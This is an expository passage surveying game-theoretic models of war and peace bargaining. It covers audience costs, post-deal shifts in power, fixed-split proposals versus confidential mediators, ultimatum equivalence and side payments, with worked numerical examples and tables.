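Information makes a side concede sooner if it learns it has little to gain, and hold out longer if it learns it has a lot to gain. The first effect is stronger because the confrontation ends as soon as either side concedes. On average, each side plans to run as much risk as before, but the first concession comes earlier.

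Sorokin and Winter prove that any improvement of this kind makes peace more likely and both sides better off, as long as the two sides start out alike, their benefits are independent, and both improve equally. Higher stakes make peace less likely. In one of their examples, when the average benefit rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the probability of peace falls from 87.3% to 80.6% and each side's expected payoff falls from 1.155 to 1.120.

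In this model, hotlines or early warning systems that only make disaster less likely at each stage do not change the probability of peace, because the sides escalate further until they face the same risk as before.

If only one side learns more, the effect depends on where the two sides start. When they start out alike, a small improvement in one side's information raises the probability of peace by about half as much as the same improvement in both sides' information.

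When the two sides start out unequally informed, giving one side better information can make peace less likely. Suppose all benefits from 0 to 1 are equally likely and side 2 knows its own exactly, but side 1 knows little more than that its benefit is probably near one half. Side 1 then concedes almost at once against most opponents, and the chance of peace is above 99.99%. If side 1 learns more, it becomes willing to hold out, and the chance of peace at first drops below 87.3%, returning to that figure only when side 1 is fully informed. In numerical searches, Sorokin and Winter found no case where a large one-sided improvement made peace less likely between sides that started out equally informed, but they do not know whether one exists.

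These results also depend on how Sorokin and Winter choose among several equilibria. They assume that each side has a tiny chance of being a type that never concedes, then let that chance shrink to zero.

### Leaders who pay for backing down

A leader may value victory more than the country does, or fear that voters will punish them for giving in. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. A public threat can be believable because the leader would lose votes by backing down, so audience costs might seem to distinguish strong sides from weak ones without a war.

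*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* explains why audience costs do not separate strong leaders from weak ones in a procedure that never ends in war. Suppose a leader loses 0.1 by accepting less than half the prize. Strong and weak leaders lose the same 0.1, because the penalty depends on the settlement and not on how well the army would have fought. Both therefore make whichever claim brings the best result after the penalty. Audience costs can help to separate them only if some claims carry a risk of war, because only then does a leader's strength affect which claim is best.

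What does matter is how much of the cost of war the leader personally bears. In the model, both leaders and citizens must accept a settlement, and each state's claim is a weighted average of what the two groups expect from war. Peace can be guaranteed only if the claims of the strongest type on each side add up to no more than the prize:

γ₁L₁ + (1 − γ₁)C₁ + γ₂L₂ + (1 − γ₂)C₂ ≤ 1.

Here L is the war payoff of the strongest type's leaders, C is its citizens' war payoff, and γ is the leaders' weight in the state's politics. Audience costs do not appear.

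In the running example, suppose war costs citizens 0.2 but leaders only 0.05. A strong side's citizens then expect 0.45 from war and its leaders 0.6. If the two groups have equal weight, each state claims 0.525, and the two claims together exceed the prize. If leaders bore the full cost, each state would claim only 0.45. With the lower cost, peace can be guaranteed only if leaders' weight is at most one third.

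The conclusion that audience costs are irrelevant applies only to whether peace is possible under some system of penalties, which the model treats as a way of sharing the settlement between leaders and citizens. A particular penalty can still prevent a deal. If a strong leader on each side had a war payoff of 0.45 and lost 0.1 by accepting any compromise, each would need 0.55 to settle, and together they would need more than the total of 1 being divided.

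### When strength changes after the deal

A settlement that satisfies both sides may fail if one of them later becomes stronger. Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, studies this problem without any private information. A government proposes how to divide a country's resources with a rebel group. The rebels' strength then changes by a random amount, perhaps because allies join or desert them. Both sides see the change but cannot renegotiate, and either can start a war, which leaves a share θ of the resources for the winner.

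Suppose the two sides start with equal arms, each side's chance of winning is its share of their total strength, and the change can multiply or divide the rebels' strength by any factor up to m. At their strongest, the rebels would win m/(1 + m) of the time. At their weakest, the government would win that often. Each side therefore needs a share of at least θm/(1 + m) to keep the peace whatever happens, and one division can satisfy both only if

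2θm/(1 + m) ≤ 1, or m ≤ 1/(2θ − 1).

This is the same peace condition, with each side's best possible luck in place of its strongest type. The rebels cannot be at their strongest and their weakest at the same time, but the same division has to prevent war in both cases. As before, an even split always works if war destroys at least half the resources.

When θ is 0.7, the largest allowable factor is 2.5. If the rebels' strength can at most double or halve, each side needs 46.7% of the total, and any division that gives both sides at least that much keeps the peace. If their strength can triple or fall to a third, each side needs 52.5%, so no division works. The change can rule out a peaceful division even if it leaves the rebels no stronger on average. When θ is 0.9, the largest allowable factor is only 1.25.

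Unequal arms make a deal more robust, because a much weaker side has little to gain from war even after a lucky shift in power. If the government starts three times as strong as the rebels and θ is 0.7, the limit rises from 2.5 to about 3.3.

But the government might not choose a division that guarantees peace even when one exists. For this part, Taylor assumes that all changes are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling is as likely as a halving. The table applies her formulas to the government that starts three times as strong.

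| Largest factor by which the rebels' strength can change | Smallest rebel share that guarantees peace | Rebel share the government offers | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 31.8% | 30.3% | 5% |
| 3 | 35.0% | 27.9% | 19% |

Until the factor reaches about 2.4, greater uncertainty gets the rebels a better offer, because the government offers enough to prevent a war even if they become as strong as possible. Beyond that point, the government offers less and risks a war if the rebels become strong enough to fight. At a factor of 3, taking this risk raises the government's expected payoff from 0.65 to 0.658 and lowers the rebels' from 0.35 to 0.286. The offer resembles the ultimatum in Fearon's model, except that neither side has private information.

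Taylor presents the switch to gambling as a general result of rising uncertainty. But under the same formulas, the switch does not happen between equals at θ = 0.7, where the government prefers to guarantee peace whenever it can.

Taylor recommends monitoring and arms inspections, such as those in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to limit how much strength can change unnoticed. The rebels may not welcome them, because up to a point they get more by being unpredictable.

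Renegotiation would be a more direct solution. Both sides know the odds after the change, so both would prefer some new division to war, however far the balance of power had shifted. Taylor rules out renegotiation because belligerents often find it hard to resume talks. She cites the Nigerian Civil War, which lasted three years without a ceasefire despite international efforts to arrange one.

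## 2021 to 2026: how far a take-it-or-leave-it offer can go

Taylor's government makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Many peace proposals work the same way, with someone proposing a division that each side accepts or refuses. When the peace condition fails, a single division cannot prevent every war, but it can still prevent some.

In the running example at θ = 0.8, each strong side expects 0.52 from war, so no split satisfies two strong sides. If someone proposes an even split, every strong side refuses and every weak side accepts. Only pairs of weak sides settle, and 75% of disputes end in war.

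A 64–36 split does better. The favoured side accepts it whether it is strong or weak. The other side accepts if it is weak, because it then expects only 0.28 from war. If it is strong, it refuses, so war breaks out half the time.

No fixed split can prevent war more than 50% of the time. Suppose the strong types of both sides sometimes accepted a split. Let μ be the chance that an opponent who accepts is strong. War against such an opponent is worth 0.64 − 0.24μ to a strong side and 0.24 less to a weak side, so whenever a side's strong type is willing to accept, its weak type always accepts. Strong types then make up at most half of those who accept, so μ is at most one half and each strong side needs at least 0.52. Together they need at least 1.04, which is more than the prize. So under any fixed split, the strong type of at least one side always refuses, and since that side is strong half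 the time, war happens at least half the time.

The same proof works for any θ above 0.769, so the lowest achievable rate of war under a fixed split jumps from zero to 50% as soon as the peace condition fails. With a confidential mediator, who can vary her proposals, the lowest rate rises gradually and is only 14% at θ = 0.8.

The gap depends on how common strong sides are.

| Chance that each side is strong, at θ = 0.8 | Best fixed split | War under that split | Least war under any procedure |
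|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64–36 | 50% | 14% |
| 30% | 64–36 | 30% | 24% |
| 10% | Even | 19% | 11% |

In the last row, the 64–36 split fails because a weak side meets so few strong opponents that it expects 0.376 from war and therefore refuses 0.36.

### What the other side's acceptance reveals

In this calculation, a side's answer matters only if its opponent accepts, because a refusal by the opponent leads to war either way. Each side therefore compares the offer with a war against an opponent that has accepted it. Under the even split only weak sides accept, so a strong side should value that war at 0.64, not the 0.52 it expected beforehand.

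This reasoning can lead a side to reject a split that gives everyone at least what they expect from war. At θ = 0.76, a strong side expects 0.494 from war, so it should accept half. But if it expects strong opponents to refuse, then any opponent that accepts must be weak, and war against a weak opponent is worth 0.608. It therefore refuses too, as the other side expected. An even split thus has one equilibrium without war and another in which 75% of disputes end in war. The equilibrium with war disappears only when θ is at most 0.625, because war is then worth no more than half even against a side known to be weak.

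People may not reason this far. Students in Carrillo and Palfrey's experiment often compromised when they should have fought, apparently because they ignored what an opponent's willingness to compromise implied about that opponent's strength. Among such people, a single split could prevent more wars than the theory predicts.

### Favouring one of two identical sides

When each side's odds of winning a war are fixed, its answer to a proposal affects only whether there is a war. Kamranzadeh and Zheng study single proposals when war is an all-pay auction, in which each side chooses its effort after seeing the other's answer. A weak side that accepts a split and is then attacked has already revealed its weakness to its opponent.

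Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances, after both have answered, that side 1 and side 2 are strong. If weak sides are much weaker than strong ones, a war is worth close to

1 − min(p₁, p₂) to a strong side, and p₁ − min(p₁, p₂) to a weak side 1.

A weak side gains from war only if it looks more likely to be strong than its opponent does, while a strong side would rather look weak, as in Zheng's model.

Suppose 70% of sides are weak and the prize is worth 1. Without talks, a strong side expects 0.7 from war and a weak side nothing, so two strong sides together want 1.4 and some fighting is unavoidable. An even split seems a natural proposal for a mediator who cares equally about both sides and cannot tell them apart. If the two sides respond to it in the same way, each refuses 46% of the time and 71% of disputes end in a fight.

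Under a 70–30 split, the favoured side always accepts, so its acceptance reveals nothing about its strength. The other side refuses whenever it is strong and 29% of the time when it is weak, so half of all disputes now end in a fight. A side that refuses is therefore strong with probability 0.6, while its opponent is still strong with probability 0.3. A weak side that refuses expects 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from the fight, the same as it was offered, so it is willing to accept or refuse. It also need not fear that accepting will expose its weakness, because its acceptance ends the dispute.

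| Proposal, when 70% of sides are weak | Disputes that end in a fight | Sum of both sides' expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.42 |
| Even split | 71% | 0.80 |
| 70–30 | 50% | 0.875 |

The favoured side expects 0.455 and the other 0.42, both at least double the 0.21 each would expect without a proposal. A mediator concerned about fairness could toss a coin to decide which side to favour, though Kamranzadeh and Zheng note that coin tosses are rarely used when the stakes are large.

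Their theorem covers two identical sides with two types each. If the chance of being weak lies between two thirds and three quarters, the proposal with the highest sum of payoffs gives one side a share equal to that chance and the other side the rest. In this range, the same proposal also makes fighting least likely. An even split can be better when the chance of being weak is only a little above one half, where peace just fails to be possible, or close to 1. Kamranzadeh and Zheng (2018), in *A Neutral Mediator's Favoritism between Symmetric Potential Adversaries*, an early version of the work, also identify two classes of biased proposals that do worse than the unbiased one.

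Their example is the Vatican's mediation between Argentina and Chile over the Beagle Channel. With war threatening, the Pope proposed giving Chile all the disputed islands and Argentina only navigation rights and a share of the resources in part of the sea. Chile accepted at once, while Argentina hesitated and eventually agreed. These responses fit the model, but they would also fit almost any account in which one side likes the offer more than the other.

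Kamranzadeh and Zheng defend single proposals on practical grounds. A confidential mediator needs both sides to trust that she will keep what they tell her secret and follow her announced rules, while a published split requires neither kind of trust. But a single proposal can leave many more disputes to end in a fight. In Balzer and Schneider's example, where the two strengths are 1 and 3 and 80% of sides are weak, talks fail in 9% of disputes under the best procedure. If we apply Kamranzadeh and Zheng's reasoning to the same numbers, 23% of disputes end in a fight under a 55–45 split and 40% under an even split.

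### When every negotiation comes down to an ultimatum

By contrast, Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, find that in a large class of disputes long negotiations cannot produce any outcome that a single offer could not. This class covers games in which only one side has a secret, either its cost of fighting or its strength. The rules can allow offers in any order, counter-offers, retractions and any amount of talk. Chance may determine the secret at the start but plays no further part, and neither side randomises its choices.

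Under these rules, each type of the informed side either settles for certain or fights for certain. By Banks's theorem, the risk of war never falls as strength rises, so types below some cutoff in strength settle and those above it fight. All the types that settle must receive the same share, since otherwise a type with a smaller share would copy one with a larger share. If some types fight, the share equals the war payoff of the type at the cutoff. If it were higher, slightly stronger types would settle too, and if it were lower, slightly weaker types would fight. An ultimatum produces the same outcome.

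So the chance of war determines the settlement terms and the expected payoffs. In Fearon's example, where B's cost of fighting lies anywhere from 0 to 0.4, any such negotiation that ends in war a quarter of the time must give B 0.4 when it settles, leaving A with an expected payoff of 0.55. Different rules could change the terms only by changing the chance of war. Fey and Kenkel illustrate this with a game in which both sides name their demands simultaneously and fight if the demands add up to more than the prize. The game has many equilibria, and each gives the same result as some ultimatum.

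If the uninformed side could choose the rules, it could do no better than to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This second theorem also holds when the rules involve chance and when a settlement wastes part of the prize.

Fey and Kenkel show that when delay leaves the sides worse off, a side does not raise its offer after a refusal. If B expected a better second offer, every type of B would refuse the first. A would then learn nothing from the refusal and would face the same decision as before, with no reason to be more generous. Types that intend to fight do so at once, because waiting only hurts them, and the rest settle at once.

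The assumptions exclude several important cases. If the sides lose nothing by delaying, or if early battles reveal who is stronger, settlements can come later and on different terms. If the bargaining changes how the war goes, as in a surprise attack or an all-pay auction, the sides no longer have fixed war payoffs to compare with an ultimatum.

Randomizing matters most to someone who wants peace. Suppose θ is 0.9, everyone knows that side 1 is strong, and side 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side 2 needs 0.45 and side 1 expects 0.585 from war. These sum to more than 1, so no split can guarantee peace. Without randomizing, every strong side 2 fights, and half of all disputes end in war. A mediator can instead give side 2 0.28 if it admits weakness, and if it claims strength, let the two fight 63% of the time and otherwise give it 0.45. A weak side 2 then gains nothing by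 lying, and only 31% of disputes end in war.

Side 1 would not choose this procedure, because it expects 0.60 from the procedure and 0.635 from an ultimatum that leaves side 2 with 0.18 and leads to war whenever side 2 is strong. An ultimatum can therefore be best for the side that makes it even though a more elaborate procedure would prevent more wars in the same dispute.

Fey and Kenkel also looked at 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007. They counted an ultimatum when a state made a specific demand, backed it with a threat of force and set a deadline. War followed in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14%). Earlier writers had expected ultimatums to make war more likely. Fey and Kenkel suggest that the rates are similar because states choose whichever form of bargaining suits them, and all the best forms lead to the same risk of war.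 But eight wars are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, as they acknowledge. States might also issue ultimatums mainly when they expect the other side to give in.

### When one side sets the rules

In Fey and Kenkel's model, the uninformed side makes the offer. Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, studies what happens when one side can choose the whole bargaining procedure and may be the informed side. In her model, neither side has to accept terms that it knows are worse than war.

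Suppose war costs each side 0.1. Only one side knows whether it is strong and would win 65% of the time, or weak and would win 35% of the time. The two types are equally likely. The strong type expects 0.55 from war and the uninformed side expects 0.4 on average, so a fixed split could guarantee peace.

If the uninformed side sets the rules, it makes an ultimatum. An offer of 0.55 would keep the peace and leave it with 0.45. Only the weak type accepts an offer of 0.25, so that offer gives the uninformed side 0.75 half the time and a war worth 0.25 the other half, or 0.5 on average. It therefore makes the lower offer, and half of all disputes end in war. Fearon described the same gamble, but in his version the secret is the cost of fighting rather than strength.

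If the informed side sets the rules, it can show its strength by making a low offer. When weak, it offers the opponent 0.55, which the opponent accepts. When strong, it offers only 0.25, which the opponent refuses 60% of the time. That risk is just high enough to stop a weak side from making the low offer too. A strong side gets 0.55 on average from war and 0.75 if the opponent accepts, so it expects 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.63, while a weak side expects 0.45. War breaks out in 30% of disputes.

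Both types could instead keep the peace by offering 0.4 and keeping 0.6. Since this offer reveals nothing about strength, the opponent compares it with its average war payoff and accepts. The weak type would prefer this, but the strong type would lose 0.03. Averaged over both types, the informed side expects 0.6 from the peaceful offer and only 0.54 from the risky one. If it could commit to a procedure before learning its strength, it would choose the peaceful one. Kim found a similar problem when sides choose a mediator after learning their strength.

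In both cases there is no war if the informed side is likely enough to be strong. The threshold is the same:

Δ / (Δ + c₁ + c₂),

where Δ is the difference that strength makes to the odds of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the two costs of war. Here it is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Below the threshold, the informed side's strong type fights with a probability equal to the threshold, whereas a strong type that receives an ultimatum from an uninformed side always fights. So, in this model, there is less war when the side with the secret has the power.

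The risk of war also depends on whose cost of fighting is secret. If only the rule-setter's own cost is secret, both sides know the opponent's war payoff, so the rule-setter offers exactly that amount and there is no war. If the opponent's cost is secret, the rule-setter makes an offer that risks war, as in Fearon's ultimatum, even though Fey and Ramsay (2011) proved that some procedure could guarantee peace.

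Leventoğlu points out that an ordinary ultimatum game also has an equilibrium in which the weak type sometimes bluffs by copying the strong type's low offer. A side with full control over the rules would not choose that outcome, so she concludes that bluffing can cause war only if neither side has that control.

### Paying the opponent to stand aside, or asking to be paid

In the models so far, an offer divides the prize. Lu, Lu and Riis (2026), in *Peace Through Side Payments*, study settlements in which one side gets the whole prize and the other gets a payment. War is again an all-pay auction. Each side privately knows how much it values the prize. A side that values it more is willing to exert more effort, so a high value works like strength.

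Suppose each side's value for the prize is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 3, and side 1 can offer to pay side 2 to stand aside. By Lu and colleagues' formulas, any payment from about 0.45 to 1 can lead to certain peace, which makes peace "implementable" in Zheng's terms, provided side 2 would take a different offer as a sign that side 1 is weak.

However, peace can never be secure here, because whatever side 1 pays, one side can hope to gain by departing from the agreement. A side 2 that values the prize at 3 might refuse, hoping that side 1 will mistake it for the weakest type. It could then win with an effort of 2 and gain 1, so a secure payment must be at least 1. But if side 1 offered 0.5, side 2 might conclude that side 1 values the prize at 3. Side 2 would then expect to gain nothing from war, so it would accept. Side 1 therefore has a reason to offer less than 1.

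The argument holds for all distributions of values in the model. If underestimated, side 2's strongest type could gain at most its value minus the highest effort it would face. Side 1's strongest type never spends everything the prize is worth to it, because its opponent does not know how strong it is. Side 2 could expect strictly less if it believed it was facing that type. There is always a gap between the two amounts, and a payment inside it tempts side 1.

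With the same values, a mediator can secure peace by proposing an even split. She gains nothing by offering less, and the sides cannot change her proposal. The difficulty arises when the proposer keeps whatever it does not offer the other side.

The result changes if side 1 instead asks to be paid for standing aside. Lu and colleagues apply one of the tests that Zheng used on his own results, which requires side 2 to attribute an unexpected request to side 1's strongest type. Side 2 would therefore agree to any request below its own lowest possible value, which is 2 here. Only a request for exactly 2 passes the test, because side 1 has no reason to ask for less and the weakest type of side 2 would refuse to pay more.

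A request can also make peace secure, because side 1 already receives the most that every type of side 2 would pay and cannot gain by asking for less. But the conditions are narrow:

- Side 1's highest value must exceed side 2's lowest value, but by no more than a factor of two. Otherwise a strong side 1 would rather fight or ask for more.
- Side 1 must be strong enough that the weakest type of side 2, which gives up everything the prize is worth to it, cannot hope that side 1 would back down if it refused.
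- The gap between side 1's highest and lowest values must be no larger than side 2's lowest value, so that a strong side 1 does not gain by provoking a fight in which it is underestimated.

When both sides' values run from 2 to 3, the request keeps the peace but is not secure. If side 1 took a refusal as a sign of strength, it would give up 15% of the time, and the weakest type of side 2 would do better by refusing. If side 1's values instead run from 2.9 to 3.2, the request is secure. So this kind of peace depends on a close match between the two sides, and on a request that leaves the weakest payer with nothing.

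### How much a simple offer loses

Fey and Kenkel conclude that theorists can model crises as ultimatums with "surprisingly little loss of generality", but Hörner and colleagues and Balzer and Schneider build procedures that settle many disputes a single split would not. The findings are compatible because the papers address different questions under different assumptions.

The number of sides with secrets matters most. The running example has two, and single offers then lose a lot:

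| Procedure in the running example at θ = 0.8 | Disputes that end in war |
|---|---|
| Even split | 75% |
| 64–36 split | 50% |
| Both sides name their demands at once | 25% |
| Open talks with honest announcements | 20.6% |
| Confidential mediator or arbitrator | 14.3% |

Most of the gain comes from letting the terms depend on both sides' strength, which does not require a mediator. When both sides name their demands at once, they reach a result that no single split can match, even though the game has no chance moves. Fey and Kenkel's equivalence therefore does not extend to disputes in which both sides' strength is secret, and it is not evidence that mediation is pointless there.

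A peacemaker can prevent every war with a fixed split if only costs are secret or if the peace condition holds. More elaborate procedures have an advantage only when strength is secret and war would destroy too little to meet that condition.

The crisis data show similar rates of war with and without an ultimatum, as Fey and Kenkel's theory predicts. But they cannot show which assumptions fit real disputes or how many of those wars a good mediator could have prevented.

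Casella and colleagues' experiment comes closer, and it suggests that elaborate mediation has a much smaller advantage in practice than in theory. When half of all sides were strong, the computer mediator settled 55% of disputes, far fewer than in theory. A fixed 70–30 split would settle 50% in theory, and 40% if weak sides refused the 30 as often as they did with the computer. When strong sides were rarer, the fixed split came out ahead in the same calculation. The experiment did not include a fixed split, so this comparison assumes that students would have answered it as they answered the computer's proposals.
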